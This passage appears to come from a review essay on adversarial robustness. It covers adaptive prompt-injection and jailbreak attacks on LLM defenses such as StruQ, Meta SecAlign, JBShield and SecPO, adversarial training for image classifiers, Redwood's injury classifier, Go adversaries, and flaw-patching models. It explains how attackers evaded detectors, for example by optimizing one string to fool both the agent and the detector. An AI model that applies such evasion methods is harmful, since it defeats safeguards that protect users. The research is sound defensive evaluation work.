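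Automated attackers find such errors quickly because they optimize for the score. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, they at one point let the attacking model choose both its attack and the phrase the target should produce. The model found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to repeat it too, which earned a high score without testing the defense. The team manually checked every attack it reported to rule out such errors.

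Prompt injection is easier to grade than jailbreaks because a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent the attacker's email. But simple checks can also be wrong. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,024 answers from a benchmark that counts an injection as successful if the answer contains a particular word. This rule wrongly counted 67 answers as successful attacks, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". When they also required nine judgments from three language models to all confirm a success, they found no errors in the same sample.

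Text also makes the search harder. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace a word with a different one. The gradient helps narrow down the possible swaps, which the attacker then has to test. GCG typically tests 512 swaps in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to write a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). It also optimizes a stand-in for the attacker's goal, usually the probability that the answer opens with an agreeable phrase. The model may open with that phrase and still say nothing harmful.

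Human judgment can make up for much of this. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion wrote a prompt template, sometimes adjusting it to the model, then made random changes to a suffix and kept those that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. With GPT-4 as the grader, they reached a 100 percent success rate on GPT-4o, several Llama models and a model trained to resist GCG. Different models were vulnerable to different templates, so much of the attack's strength came from people noticing what worked on each.

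Finally, companies update many leading models without announcing it, and often patch a reported attack directly. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but these changes stop researchers from repeating a test or measuring progress between versions.

### Gradient attacks on agent defenses

Gradients remain useful when the attacker has full access to a small model. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, seven months before *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing outside text, and extra training. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense tested on each agent.

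To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues optimized one string for two goals at once:

$$L_{\text{total}}=w\,L_{\text{agent}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to use the attacker's tool, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. One detector, a classifier trained to recognize prompt injections, flagged 61 percent of the original injections. After the optimization, it flagged 1 percent of the attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent of those on the Llama agent. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach against image detectors in 2017.

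The paraphrasing defense scrambles optimized strings, and strings optimized without accounting for it succeeded only 8 percent of the time against the Llama agent. When Zhan and colleagues optimized a string to survive paraphrasing, the success rate rose to 54 percent.

The results cover a narrow range of systems. The attackers could see every parameter of the agent and the detector, and the team tested each defense alone, although real products often combine several. The original injections had succeeded only 9 percent of the time against the Llama agent with no defense, so part of the jump to over 50 percent reflects a stronger attack and would have appeared even with no defense.

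### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Attackers sometimes also propose a better defense. Derya and Sunar (2026) did so in *Revisiting JBShield*, after attacking JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. JBShield calculates one score for how "toxic" the activations look and another for how much they resemble a known type of jailbreak, and it flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its inventors had reported that in some settings no attack succeeded, not even attacks they described as adaptive, but they had not published the details of those adaptive attacks.

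JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so an attacker only has to lower one. Derya and Sunar first tried to weaken the model's tendency to refuse and ignored the detector, which worked for 6 percent of their attack strings. They then tried to lower the toxic score at the same time. The jailbreak score stayed high for every string, so the successful attacks avoided detection through the toxic score alone. On Llama-3-8B, their best setting had a reported success rate of 53.4 percent.

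That figure leaves out requests for which the optimization produced no usable string. It produced one for 88 of 100 harmful requests, so the combined attack worked on 47 of the 100. Lowering the toxic score alone had a reported success rate of 50 percent, but it produced strings for 94 requests, so it also worked on 47. The combined attack was therefore no better by this count, though either result refutes a claim of 0 percent success.

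The break gave Derya and Sunar the idea for a new detector. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in the activations of many models, along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. The attack strings had left the activations in an unusual position between the two groups in one layer of the network, and further processing moved them toward the harmful group in a later layer. Ordinary prompts kept a steadier position. The new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification or RTV, measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and five positions in the text, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how far these numbers, $f(x)$, lie from those of a typical prompt:

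$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for a group of ordinary prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. RTV calculates a prompt's distance from a harmless group and from a plainly harmful group, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. It leaves plainly harmful requests to the model's own refusal training.

RTV caught all 164 attack strings that had beaten JBShield, with its threshold set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They suggest that the attacker faces a conflict, because pushing the activations away from refusal also makes them look unlike those of a harmless prompt.

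This is an improvement, but 7 percent is probably well below the true worst case. Most of the attacks ran close to their limit of 600 steps, so more might have succeeded with a higher limit. RTV also did worse against older attacks than against the new one. It caught only 58 percent of prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to reword requests fluently, and 72 percent from AutoDAN. JBShield had caught 77 and 97 percent of these, but it had seen examples of each type of attack. A missed prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, but a sensible attacker would still start with fluent rewording. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model, and nobody else has yet had the chance to attack it as they attacked JBShield.

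### What the inventors of broken defenses did next

The tests refuted specific claims. For example, Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but an attacker who adapted to the defense could succeed 96 percent of the time. Whether such a result leads to a better defense depends on what people do next, and Meta SecAlign is the best-documented case.

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner had worked on both StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and Wagner had also broken many image defenses with Carlini. In October 2026, Chen, Wagner and three others, including Sitawarin from the attacking team, published SecPO, a new way of training a model to resist prompt injection. They identified two faults in Meta SecAlign. It had trained on weak, fixed attacks, and training on such attacks had already failed to make image classifiers robust. Its training objective also penalized the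 model for moving away from the undefended model's behavior on injected inputs, which was the behavior they wanted to change. SecPO trains on stronger attacks and instead compares the model with the undefended model's answer to the same input without the injection.

SecPO was tested against the search attack that had broken Meta SecAlign, with 800 attempts allowed on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack succeeded in 81.3 percent of scenarios against the undefended open model Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8 percent after Meta SecAlign training, and 8.8 percent (seven scenarios) after SecPO training. The SecPO-trained model completed ordinary tasks about as well as before the training.

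Chen and colleagues separated the contribution of attack research from that of the new objective on a different benchmark. For a small Llama model, training on stronger attacks cut the attack success rate from 89.1 to 29.2 percent, and the new objective cut it further to 12.3 percent. For the larger Qwen model, the stronger attacks cut it from 93.7 to 60.9 percent, and the new objective cut it to 13.3 percent. So on the larger model, the objective, which came from analyzing how the defense was trained, reduced the success rate more than the stronger attacks did. But because the attacks were always added first, these comparisons don't show what the objective would have achieved without them.

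The adaptive test revealed the improvement. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time after Meta SecAlign's training and never after SecPO's. A team that relied on those figures would have had little reason to replace Meta SecAlign and could hardly have told that SecPO was much better. The strongest argument for using attacks to test language models is that defenders need them to recognize a better defense, even though the attacks don't supply one.

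Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SecPO may still fail against a stronger attack. They tested the model with its reasoning turned off and assumed that the agent always knows which text to trust. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task, much like those that beat Prompt Sandwiching a year earlier. SecPO is also the work of one team with unusual experience in both attack and defense, so it doesn't show that broken defenses usually lead to better ones.

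Other groups kept attacking the older defense, Meta SecAlign. *Learning to Inject* (February 2026) and *PISmith* (March 2026) each trained an attacking model and found that Meta SecAlign stopped nearly all static attacks but not the trained model's attacks. These results added little to what Nasr and colleagues had shown about Meta SecAlign the previous October. Their value lies in the new attack methods, and Chen and colleagues used PISmith as one of their tests of SecPO.

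Leading models have become harder to attack since 2025, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than static ones. Jain and colleagues found that attacks on three 2026 models succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, but between 8.3 and 19 percent of the time within 15 adaptive rounds. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that injections collected in a large public competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In the same paper, stronger automated attackers still succeeded against every Gemini version tested, with Google's additional safeguards turned off. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from published attacks, because the companies keep most of their training methods private.

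Kurakin and colleagues also point out that most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so others can't run the same test when a new model appears. Nasr and colleagues did not release the code for their search attack. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack with cheaper models and published it. A full run on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios costs less than $200, even if every attack fails.

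## Training models on attacks

Both image defenses that survived Athalye and colleagues' tests in 2018 used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training. If attacks can add robustness directly, the gain should appear in models trained this way.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what such training should achieve. Their formula takes the expected maximum loss, which measures worst-case behavior, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make it as small as possible:

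$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture $x$, and $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss, and the developer chooses $\theta$ to lower it. If the loss were close to zero for every picture and every allowed change, no attack within the threat model would work, including attacks that nobody had invented yet.

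Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. In each training step on CIFAR-10, the program takes a batch of pictures and adds random noise, changing no pixel by more than 8 on the scale of 255. It then runs seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2, with the same limit of 8. It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, then discards them. When the same picture comes up again, the network has changed, and the program attacks the original picture from a new random start.

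Training holds the altered pictures fixed while adjusting the network's parameters, even though a network with different parameters would have faced different attacks. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that if the function is smooth and the attack has found the worst picture, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on that picture also reduces the maximum. Neither condition quite holds, since these networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell consistently during training.

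PGD might also have missed much more damaging changes. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they concluded that an attacker who relied on gradients was unlikely to do much better. This conclusion has held up well. They measured 45.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 20-round attack, and the leaderboard RobustBench lists their model at 44.0 percent under AutoAttack. Many other defenses from those years lost far more accuracy when someone tested them properly.

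### Why the attacks have to be fresh

Generating one large set of adversarial examples and training on it repeatedly could save a lot of computation, but the maximum in the formula depends on the network's current parameters. An example that was the worst case when it was generated may be harmless to the network a few thousand updates later.

Mądry and colleagues' results show how quickly old attacks stop working. The network they trained on attacks classified 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 86.0 percent of pictures altered by PGD to fool an ordinarily trained copy of the same network. When PGD of the same strength targeted the attack-trained network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0 percent. Training on a stored set of attacks made for an undefended network would therefore soon have stopped helping much, even though new attacks could still fool the network on half the pictures.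 Mądry and colleagues also judged that an earlier proposal, training on attacks made for other, similar networks, offered no effective defense against a white-box attacker, who could still use PGD on the trained network directly.

Fresh attacks can also be too weak. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on it with large allowed changes, the networks learned to handle only that kind of alteration. They had no robustness against PGD and did poorly on ordinary pictures. With smaller allowed changes, one step came close to what PGD found, so the method was reasonable to train on.

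The network also has to be large enough. A robust classifier must give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each picture, which takes a more complicated boundary between the classes than classifying only the picture itself correctly. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every picture to the same class when trained against PGD.

Training on attacks takes a lot of compute. Later researchers usually run ten attack rounds per training step, which requires about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Images are still a favorable case, because a program can find a strong new attack in a handful of gradient steps and nobody has to check whether it succeeded.

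### Thirty points on CIFAR-10

The table gives the best robust accuracy on RobustBench up to each year, for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. It uses each model's lowest known robust accuracy, which sometimes comes from an attack stronger than AutoAttack. The third column includes only models trained without extra or generated images.

| Year | Best overall | Best on CIFAR-10's own images | What the new overall leader used |
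|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% | PGD training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 53.1% | Extra unlabeled images |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 57.1% | Extra images and a larger network |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 57.7% | Extra images and better data augmentation |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 58.0% | No new leader |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 58.0% | 50 million generated images and a redesigned network |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 58.1% | 300 million generated images and a still larger network |

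The 2024 model still led the leaderboard in April 2026. An ordinarily trained network there gets 94.8 percent of unaltered pictures right and none under attack. The first 44 points of accuracy under attack therefore came from the attack-based objective, and the later gains built on it.

Some entries differ in only one or two respects, which helps to separate the causes of the other 30 points. Mądry and colleagues' listed model and the best 2022 model in the third column have the same network design and size, and neither used extra images. The 14 points between them came from better training methods. One of these, from 2019, is a loss function called TRADES:

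$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the original picture. The second penalizes the network for changing its answer under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight $\beta$ lets the developer trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. The first TRADES model on the leaderboard reached 53.1 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for an earlier model with the same network design.

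Extra data had a similarly large effect. In 2020, one team's large network reached 57.1 percent when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images and 65.9 percent when trained with additional ones. A smaller network from the same team reached 62.8 percent with extra images, so the larger size added about three points. These numbers come from finished models, not controlled experiments, so the teams may have changed other settings too.

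In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment by training 320 models with different combinations of settings. They then fitted a program to predict robust accuracy from those settings. Its predictions depended most on generated data, the choice of loss and the size of the network, and less on the number of attack rounds, which ranged from one to ten. The best accuracy grew only as the 0.01 power of computation, so ten times as much computation would raise 60 percent to about 61.4. The exact estimates are uncertain, because their best model reached only 60.1 percent and their rebuilt version of one published model scored more than three points below the original figure.

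The attack used in training hardly changed over these years. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds and Bartoldson and colleagues used ten for the 2024 record, both with steps of 2. PGD was a decisive contribution from attack research, but attacks invented later did little to make image classifiers more robust through training. The researchers who added 30 points mostly worked on losses, data and networks.

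New attacks did help to show which gains were real. In 2024, MeanSparse added a filtering step to the record model and seemed to raise its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7 to 75.3 percent. An adaptive attack then reduced this to 73.1 percent, slightly below the model without the filter. The attack used the remedy from 2018, a smooth substitute for the filter's gradient. RobustBench shows the corrected figure and ranks the filtered model second. Yet *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still calls the filtered model the most robust and gives the uncorrected 75.28 percent.

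### What the remaining quarter consists of

To predict how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality, then fitted curves to the results. The curves helped them choose efficient settings, and a network less than a third the size of the previous state of the art did about one point better with the same computing budget. But the curves level off near 90 percent, and reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips then available.

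Part of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, and often misclassified them too. Some pictures no longer showed anything recognizable, and others clearly looked like a different class. This undermines the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 can't alter what a picture shows, at least for tiny images attacked through a robust network. If people recognized every picture that the model got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90 percent. Excluding 727 pictures as invalid raises the model's score to 79.5 percent. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the finding suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

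Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. The gap has narrowed over time. The ten most robust models average 93.7 percent accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

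In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher figure, 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10, for a model that never trained on attacks. Because the model includes randomness, the evaluation used a different version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Randomized defenses have often failed against attacks designed for them. If this one withstands such attacks, that will be strong evidence that classifiers can become robust without training on attacks.

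### An injury classifier and its human attackers

Researchers have also tried adversarial training where no formula limits the attacker. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by the nonprofit Redwood Research on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. Redwood wanted a classifier that would essentially never let such a continuation through.

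Redwood first trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts, then added attacks in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier rated as harmless. GPT-3 paraphrased examples like these to make another 12,514. In the last round, contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

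The researchers measured robustness by how long contractors needed to find a new failure. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 minutes against the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure could be anywhere from 31 to 67. The gain therefore carried over to attackers without the tool, but a determined attacker can easily spend 26 minutes looking for a failure.

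On ordinary story excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. They missed so few mainly because the threshold was very strict, which also made them block about a quarter of harmless sentences. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement, but training on attacks did no visible harm to ordinary performance.

Most of the contractors' later examples were borderline, such as a passage implying that a character's father had died earlier. But Ziegler and his colleagues could still write much more blatant ones. After publication, one of them spent about 40 minutes on a passage with an explicit violent death, and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1 percent. Redwood then acknowledged that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. The team suspected that the classifier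 had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style, which would make their attacks harder without making it better at noticing injuries in general.

Something similar happened to the image networks trained on one-step attacks. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, whereas an image network faces new attacks at every update. Larger models and more frequent updates might well have helped, so the experiment doesn't prove that the method fails on text. Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, and later largely gave up adversarial training for other research.

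### New adversaries against retrained Go programs

The board game Go avoids some of these difficulties because its rules define winning and losing exactly, and a program can play as many games as the available computing power allows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) nevertheless showed that an adversary could reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary's main method, the cyclic attack, worked because KataGo misjudged groups of stones that form a ring.

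KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of its practice games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already underway. They later added positions found by online players, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against the updated KataGo, it started winning again. Reaching a given win rate took more computation than it had against the undefended program, so they thought much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

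*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested training on attacks and two other defenses, and none withstood adaptive attacks. In the 2024 preprint, one new adversary beat the strongest KataGo version from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games. It steered KataGo into repeatedly giving away two stones, rather than using the cyclic attack. The positions added to KataGo's training didn't cover this mistake. KataGo examined 512 positions per move in these games, and the adversary did less well when KataGo examined many more.

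The researchers also alternated between training an adversary to beat the current defender and training the defender against it. This resembles Mądry and colleagues' loop, but with only nine rounds. *Iterated adversarial training*, from the project's website, reports that a newly trained adversary still beat the final defender in 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, and in 4 percent when it searched 4,096. More search therefore made the defender much harder to beat, but its underlying judgment of positions still had exploitable gaps.

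Replacing the network design didn't help either. Go programs typically use convolutional networks, which analyze a board through small overlapping patches. The researchers suspected that this caused the shared weakness, so they built a program around a vision transformer instead. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new program remained vulnerable to the original cyclic attack.

Training on attacks made the next attack harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, notes that the new adversaries needed more training computation than those that beat the undefended KataGo. That is a real gain against an attacker with a fixed computing budget. But the defended programs still failed the worst-case standard, because they could be beaten in ways their training hadn't covered.

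The difference from images is probably that attacks in Go take more computation to find and vary more. In image training, seven gradient steps are enough to find a nearly worst-case picture within a small, fixed set of changes. In Go, the attacker chooses a whole strategy, and nine strategies are a tiny sample of what an opponent could try. Finding a strong new one means training another program.

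### Language models and agents

Language models resemble Go more than image classification, because attackers can write anything and good attacks are slow to find. Running a gradient search like GCG anew at every training update would take a huge amount of compute. Meta SecAlign instead trained a model on attacks collected in advance, but adaptive attacks still beat that model almost every time.

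SecPO is the best evidence that stronger training attacks help. But as on CIFAR-10, the attacks produced only part of the improvement, and on the larger of Chen and colleagues' two models, the new training objective contributed more than the attacks did. The result would be more convincing if outsiders trained a new attacker specifically against SecPO, as Tseng and colleagues did against KataGo.

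### Which attacks are worth training on

If good attacks are expensive, developers need to know which ones to collect. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues addressed this with AttackSHAP, their name for an attack's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the attacks.

Suppose a defender has three attacks. A and B expose the same weakness, so training on either one or both raises safety by 0.30. C exposes a different weakness and always adds 0.10. The defender can train on the three attacks in six possible orders. A adds 0.30 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its score, the average over all six, is 0.15. B's score is also 0.15, and C's is 0.10. The scores add up to 0.40, the total gain from training on all three attacks.

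A defender who can train on only two attacks might pick those with the highest scores, A and B, and gain 0.30. Picking A and C would gain 0.40. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but its scores don't show which attacks overlap. Redundancy can also push the scores very low. If ten attacks, rather than two, exposed the first weakness, each would score only 0.03, and C would rank first. Many published jailbreaks are redundant in this way because they are variations on one idea.

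The weak rank correlation (0.215) between success rate and usefulness came from ten categories of attack, one model and one defense that only put examples in the prompt. If we treat the ten categories as a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Optimized suffixes ranked seventh for usefulness with a safety score of 0.846 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the top category, which pressures the model not to refuse, scored only 0.904. That category also had the second-highest success rate, at 27 percent.

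In a different experiment by Zhou and colleagues, on the model Ministral-3-8B, choosing attacks by success rate worked better than choosing at random when the defender could use four attacks, but not when they could use only two. The researchers again put examples in the prompt, and their score combined resistance to jailbreaks with a smaller weight for not refusing harmless requests. With no defense, the score was 0.196. Examples from the four most successful attacks raised it to 0.861, compared with an average of 0.534 for five random sets of four. Examples from the two most successful attacks gave 0.572, slightly below the random average of 0.618.

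Zhou and colleagues' own method did best in both cases. It starts with the most useful single attack, then repeatedly adds whichever attack improves the defended model most. The four attacks it chose scored 0.940, and three of them were among the four most successful. The comparison favors this method because it chose attacks by the same score that the researchers reported.

Choosing attacks this way also takes a lot of work. To select four attacks out of ten, a developer has to build and test 34 defended systems, which is manageable when the defense is a few examples in a prompt but much less so when every system requires retraining. Zhou and colleagues did retrain another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on many different sets of attacks. After about 150 sets, they could predict the safety gained from an untried set fairly well, explaining about 83 percent of the variation. They did not report whether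 an attack's success rate predicted its usefulness for retraining, which is closer to how developers train models.

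## Finding and patching flaws in deployed models

When someone reports a jailbreak in a deployed model, the developer usually patches that attack rather than waiting to retrain the model on a broad set of attacks. It then waits for the next report. Critics call this whack-a-mole. Whether they are right depends mostly on how many flaws the model has and how hard each one is to find.

### When patches make the next flaw harder to find

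Suppose a system has $n$ flaws left, and an attacker finds each one at a rate of $b$ per hour of searching, independently of the others. The rates add up, so the average wait until the next find is

$$T=\frac{1}{n\,b}$$

One system might have 20 flaws, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 per hour, while another has 1,000 flaws, each with a rate of 0.002 per hour. The combined rate is two per hour in both cases, so an attacker needs half an hour on average to find the first flaw in either system.

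The developers patch every flaw as soon as someone finds it. After 19 patches each, the first system has one flaw left, which takes ten hours to find on average, while the second has 981 left, and finding the next one takes about 31 minutes. The second system's developers would have to patch 950 flaws in total to raise that time to ten hours, which would take about 1,500 hours of searching, compared with about 26 hours for the first system.

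Early results barely distinguish the two systems. After five patches, the average time to find a flaw is 40 minutes in the first system and 30 minutes in the second. Individual times vary so much that a handful of finds could easily come from either.

Each patch protects users less when a system has more flaws. Suppose a developer patches one flaw, and a criminal searching separately finds one of the original flaws at random. The chance that the criminal finds the patched flaw is 5 percent if the system started with 20 flaws and 0.1 percent if it started with 1,000.

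Real flaws vary in how easy they are to find, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, each found at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and 1,000 obscure ones, each found at 0.0002 per hour. The first find takes about 27 minutes on average. Once the easy flaws are patched, the average wait is five hours, more than ten times as long, but another 100 patches would raise it only to about five and a half hours. An improved attack tool that finds every flaw ten times as fast would cut all these waits to a tenth, even though the system hasn't changed.

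In the model, each patch removes exactly one flaw and adds none. With jailbreaks, it isn't obvious what counts as one flaw. Asking for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story and asking for the same recipe in a film script are one flaw if a single patch stops both, and two if it doesn't. So developers can make progress by finding more flaws or by making each patch broader.

### Twenty years of software records

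Nobody has published a long record of jailbreaks and patches for a single language model, but ordinary software has such records. In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the effort that went into finding vulnerabilities was making software safer. He assumed, as above, that every undiscovered flaw is equally likely to turn up next. If a program starts with $N$ flaws and its developers fix each one on discovery, the expected number of finds per unit of time is

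$$\text{rate}(t)=N\,b\,e^{-bt}$$

If patching is depleting the supply of flaws, people should find new ones less often as a program ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in a public vulnerability database. He examined one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no reliable downward trend. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

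In his best case for vulnerability hunting, he pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities, ignored several biases that exaggerate depletion, and got a half-life of about 2.5 years. He couldn't rule out no depletion, although his data were poor enough that they might have hidden a slow decline.

Rescorla also argued that publishing a flaw can do more harm than leaving it alone, because many users are slow to install the fix and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement. Let $C_{pub}$ be the cost of break-ins after publication, $C_{priv}$ the cost of break-ins while only a few criminals know about the flaw, and $p_r$ the probability that a criminal would otherwise have found it. Publishing reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

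$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub})>C_{pub}$$

If the chance of rediscovery, $p_r$, is 10 percent, publication is justified only if secret break-ins do more than nine times as much damage as public ones. When the supply of flaws is very large, $p_r$ is close to zero and publication is almost never justified.

This second argument applies less well to a model that its developer hosts, because the developer can change the model for every user at once without announcing what it fixed. Rescorla acknowledged that the calculation changes when a vendor can fix flaws privately. But his point about depletion still applies, since even an instant, effortless patch does little if the supply of flaws is large enough. He limited his criticism to the routine discovery of known kinds of flaw, and thought that research into new classes of vulnerability might well be worthwhile.

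Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested the same question with better data. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and traced each vulnerability through the source code to find out when it first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the version the study started from.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The one statistical model that fitted the data well implied that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period. The expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

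So patching can reduce the supply of flaws, but it was slow even here. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had estimated a faster decline, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the slower estimate. New code also kept introducing flaws, which accounted for the other 53 reports.

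The study's one serious weakness, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledged, is that it had no measure of how many people were searching for flaws or how skilled they were. People would also find fewer flaws if they lost interest in OpenBSD.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both had become more secure with age, although current developers weren't necessarily writing safer code than their predecessors. The records ended in 2020, before AI systems could do this kind of search well.

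### Firefox and curl in 2026

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it shipped 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found 271 of the flaws fixed that month. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, though it bases these ratings on how the program crashes and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in practice.

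The hundreds of flaws found in Firefox in April were already there. In terms of the model, $b$ went up while $n$ stayed roughly the same. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and one was in code that people had tested extensively with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Shi and colleagues may well have been right that Firefox was getting safer, but the older methods had left hundreds of flaws in place. A fall in the number of flaws found may only mean that one search method has found most of what it can.

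In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla wrote optimistically that the supply of flaws is limited and that defenders were becoming able to find them all. Mythos Preview had matched the best human researchers on every kind of flaw Mozilla had examined, and it hadn't found any that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla argued that future models were unlikely to discover new kinds of flaw that people couldn't understand, because people design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct. It cautioned that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand.

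That argument is much weaker for a language model. Nobody designed its parameters in modules, and nobody can read through them to check that it will refuse every harmful request. The number of ways to phrase such a request may be finite in principle, but Mozilla's reason for expecting to find every flaw doesn't apply here.

Even for ordinary software, finding all the flaws may take some time. Two weeks after the first announcement, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the latent flaws in Firefox. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data transfer tool curl, proposed measuring progress by the age of newly reported vulnerabilities. If search tools have found nearly all the flaws in the old code, the only ones left to find should be those that developers added recently, so this age should fall towards zero.

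In April 2026, neither the average and median ages of curl's vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but noted that one project is weak evidence. His test is still useful because it depends less directly on how many people are searching. Extra effort could cause a jump in reports, but if the reported flaws are old, the code still had old flaws left to find.

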